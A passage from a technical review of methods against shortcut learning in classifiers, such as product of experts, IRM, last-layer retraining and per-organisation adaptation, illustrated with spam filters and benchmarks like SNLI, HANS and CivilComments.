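A product of experts uses a second model that is deliberately limited to the shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) multiplies the two models' probabilities during training:

p̂ ∝ p × b

b is the prediction of the limited model, p is that of the main model, and p̂ is the combined prediction. The developer trains the limited model first and keeps it fixed, then trains the main model to reduce the error in p̂. When the limited model confidently predicts the right label, that error is small and the main model learns little from the example. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the limited model gets wrong or is unsure about. After training, the developer discards the limited model.

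In the two-cue corpus, the source cue is right 99% of the time and the content cue 90%. The limited model gives the source cue a weight of 4.60, and the main model learns a weight of 2.20 for the content cue. The main model is then right 90% of the time at any firm, which is 9 points worse than using both cues at the firm that supplied the training data. This calculation uses the method's assumption that the two kinds of evidence are independent within each class. If the source cue is always right, the limited model leaves almost no error, so the main model has hardly anything to learn from.

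The 2019 method requires someone to choose the shortcut features. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) instead uses a weak model to find easy patterns. For a spam filter, though, "free" may be as easy to learn as "harlow", and the main model would then give both too little weight.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports a very small loss of accuracy on SNLI, the photo-caption corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Accuracy fell from 89.3% with ordinary training of the same small language model to 89.1%. Agreement with the method's limited model, which is given only the hypothesis, fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. On 150 examples with a negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples.

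These figures are weak evidence for the method. The study gives each example a weight of 1/c^1.5, where c is the limited model's confidence, and trains on the weighted loss, rather than multiplying predictions as its title suggests. By that formula, an example with a confidence of 0.38 should count about 3.7 times as much as one with 0.91, but the reported weights differ tenfold. The study also gives the limited model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, which matters because a perfect classifier would agree with the limited model exactly as often as the limited model is right. Its comparison of different weighting strengths is labelled as simulated.

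### How the methods compare with ordinary training

The best-known sceptical result comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). It compared nine algorithms, including IRM and group DRO, using the same networks, tuning effort and seven image datasets, with 45,900 networks trained in all. Each test used a kind of image missing from training, such as sketches after training on photographs. Ordinary training did as well as the best of the other methods. The published version covers fourteen algorithms and reports that none beat ordinary training by more than one point.

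Tuning is part of the explanation. The shortcut raises accuracy on data from the training source, so a developer who chooses λ by that score will tend to choose a weak penalty. It is better to use accuracy on a source left out of training, but that requires another labelled source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for making this choice.

Later results on text depend on how the researchers defined the sources. Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier work in which IRM gave no consistent advantage under natural shifts, and little benefit when the environments were MultiNLI's genres. IRM did better when researchers built environments that differed in the strength of a known shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues' own results agree with this. The image study doesn't contradict it, since photographs and sketches need not differ in how strongly any one shortcut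 predicts the label.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods on two tasks, using shortcuts that their program had found and checked. These are the results for BERT, averaged over three runs. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat models that rely on shared words:

| Method | CivilComments, worst group | HANS after training on MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 52.4% |
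| Last-layer retraining | 71.8% | no gain |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 64.7% | 65.0% |

No method did best on both tasks. On the comments, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points but matched a published result of 70.1% that relied on human-labelled groups. On HANS, changing the pretrained model had a larger effect than any of the methods, since RoBERTa scored 74.5% with ordinary training. On the comments, however, RoBERTa's worst group scored 3.3 points lower than BERT's.

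Accuracy on the worst group can also hide a tradeoff between two kinds of error. With the program's shortcuts, the product of experts did better on harmless comments that mention a religious or ethnic group than it did with a simpler list of words, but worse on toxic comments aimed at those groups. A spam filter with the same tradeoff would block fewer legitimate messages from strangers but let more spam through.

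### Adapting the filter to each organisation

The remedies so far are meant to make one filter work everywhere. A supplier can instead ship a general filter and let each organisation retrain it on its own mail, as Graham proposed for individual users. Each retrained filter is then meant to use its organisation's vocabulary as evidence.

The simplest adaptation adjusts the filter only for the balance of ham and spam. If a filter trained on equal numbers of each gives a message a spam probability of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. At a firm where one message in twenty is spam, those odds should be divided by 19, which gives a probability of 0.32. Ismail and colleagues expect to need such a correction. In a test on real mail, a threshold set for their whole system on synthetic mail wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless messages.

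An organisation needs labelled messages to teach a classifier its local vocabulary. The gain can be large. Fomin's detector raised far fewer false alarms on Enron's mail after training on some of it. The organisation could refit only the last layer, which takes far less computing than retraining the whole network, but Hill and colleagues tested this for balancing groups, not for local mail. The training messages need to include the organisation's own spam as well as its own ham, or it will repeat Harlow's original mistake.

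Users seldom check the spam folder, so wrong labels often go uncorrected. If the organisation treats everything in that folder as confirmed spam, each round of retraining teaches the filter that the legitimate first-time senders it blocked were spammers. Checking a random sample of blocked mail would catch some of these errors, and a large part of the sample should be mail from first-time senders. The organisation also has to drop old training mail when names change, and watch for the poisoned messages that Nelson and colleagues described.

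The figures in the comparison below come from different tasks, so they show the size of each trade-off but can't be used to rank the entries. Entries without figures are judgements, because no experiment here measured them on email.

| Option | Accuracy at home | Accuracy elsewhere | Labelling effort | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes from one organisation | High | Uncertain | Its ham and spam | New mail as vocabulary changes |
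| Both classes from many organisations, with caps | Somewhat lower | Better with more variety | High, and each must give permission | New sources now and then |
| Paired texts | Loses sound local evidence | Better for the tokens in the pairs | Very high | New pairs for new frauds |
| Masking | −5.4 points on newsgroup posts | +11.7 points on web pages | A list of tokens | Updating the list |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | −1.6 points on comments | +12.9 points for the worst group, no gain on HANS | Group labels or rules for the held-out data | New groups for new shortcuts |
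| IRM | −2.2 to −11.7 points | +6.9 to +58.1 points with the shortcut reversed | The source of each text | Retuning the penalty |
| Product of experts | Up to −1.2 points on MultiNLI | +3.5 to +12.6 points on HANS | Sometimes a list of shortcuts | Retraining two models |
| Local adaptation | Probably the highest | Low until the next organisation retrains it | Labels at every organisation | Continuous |
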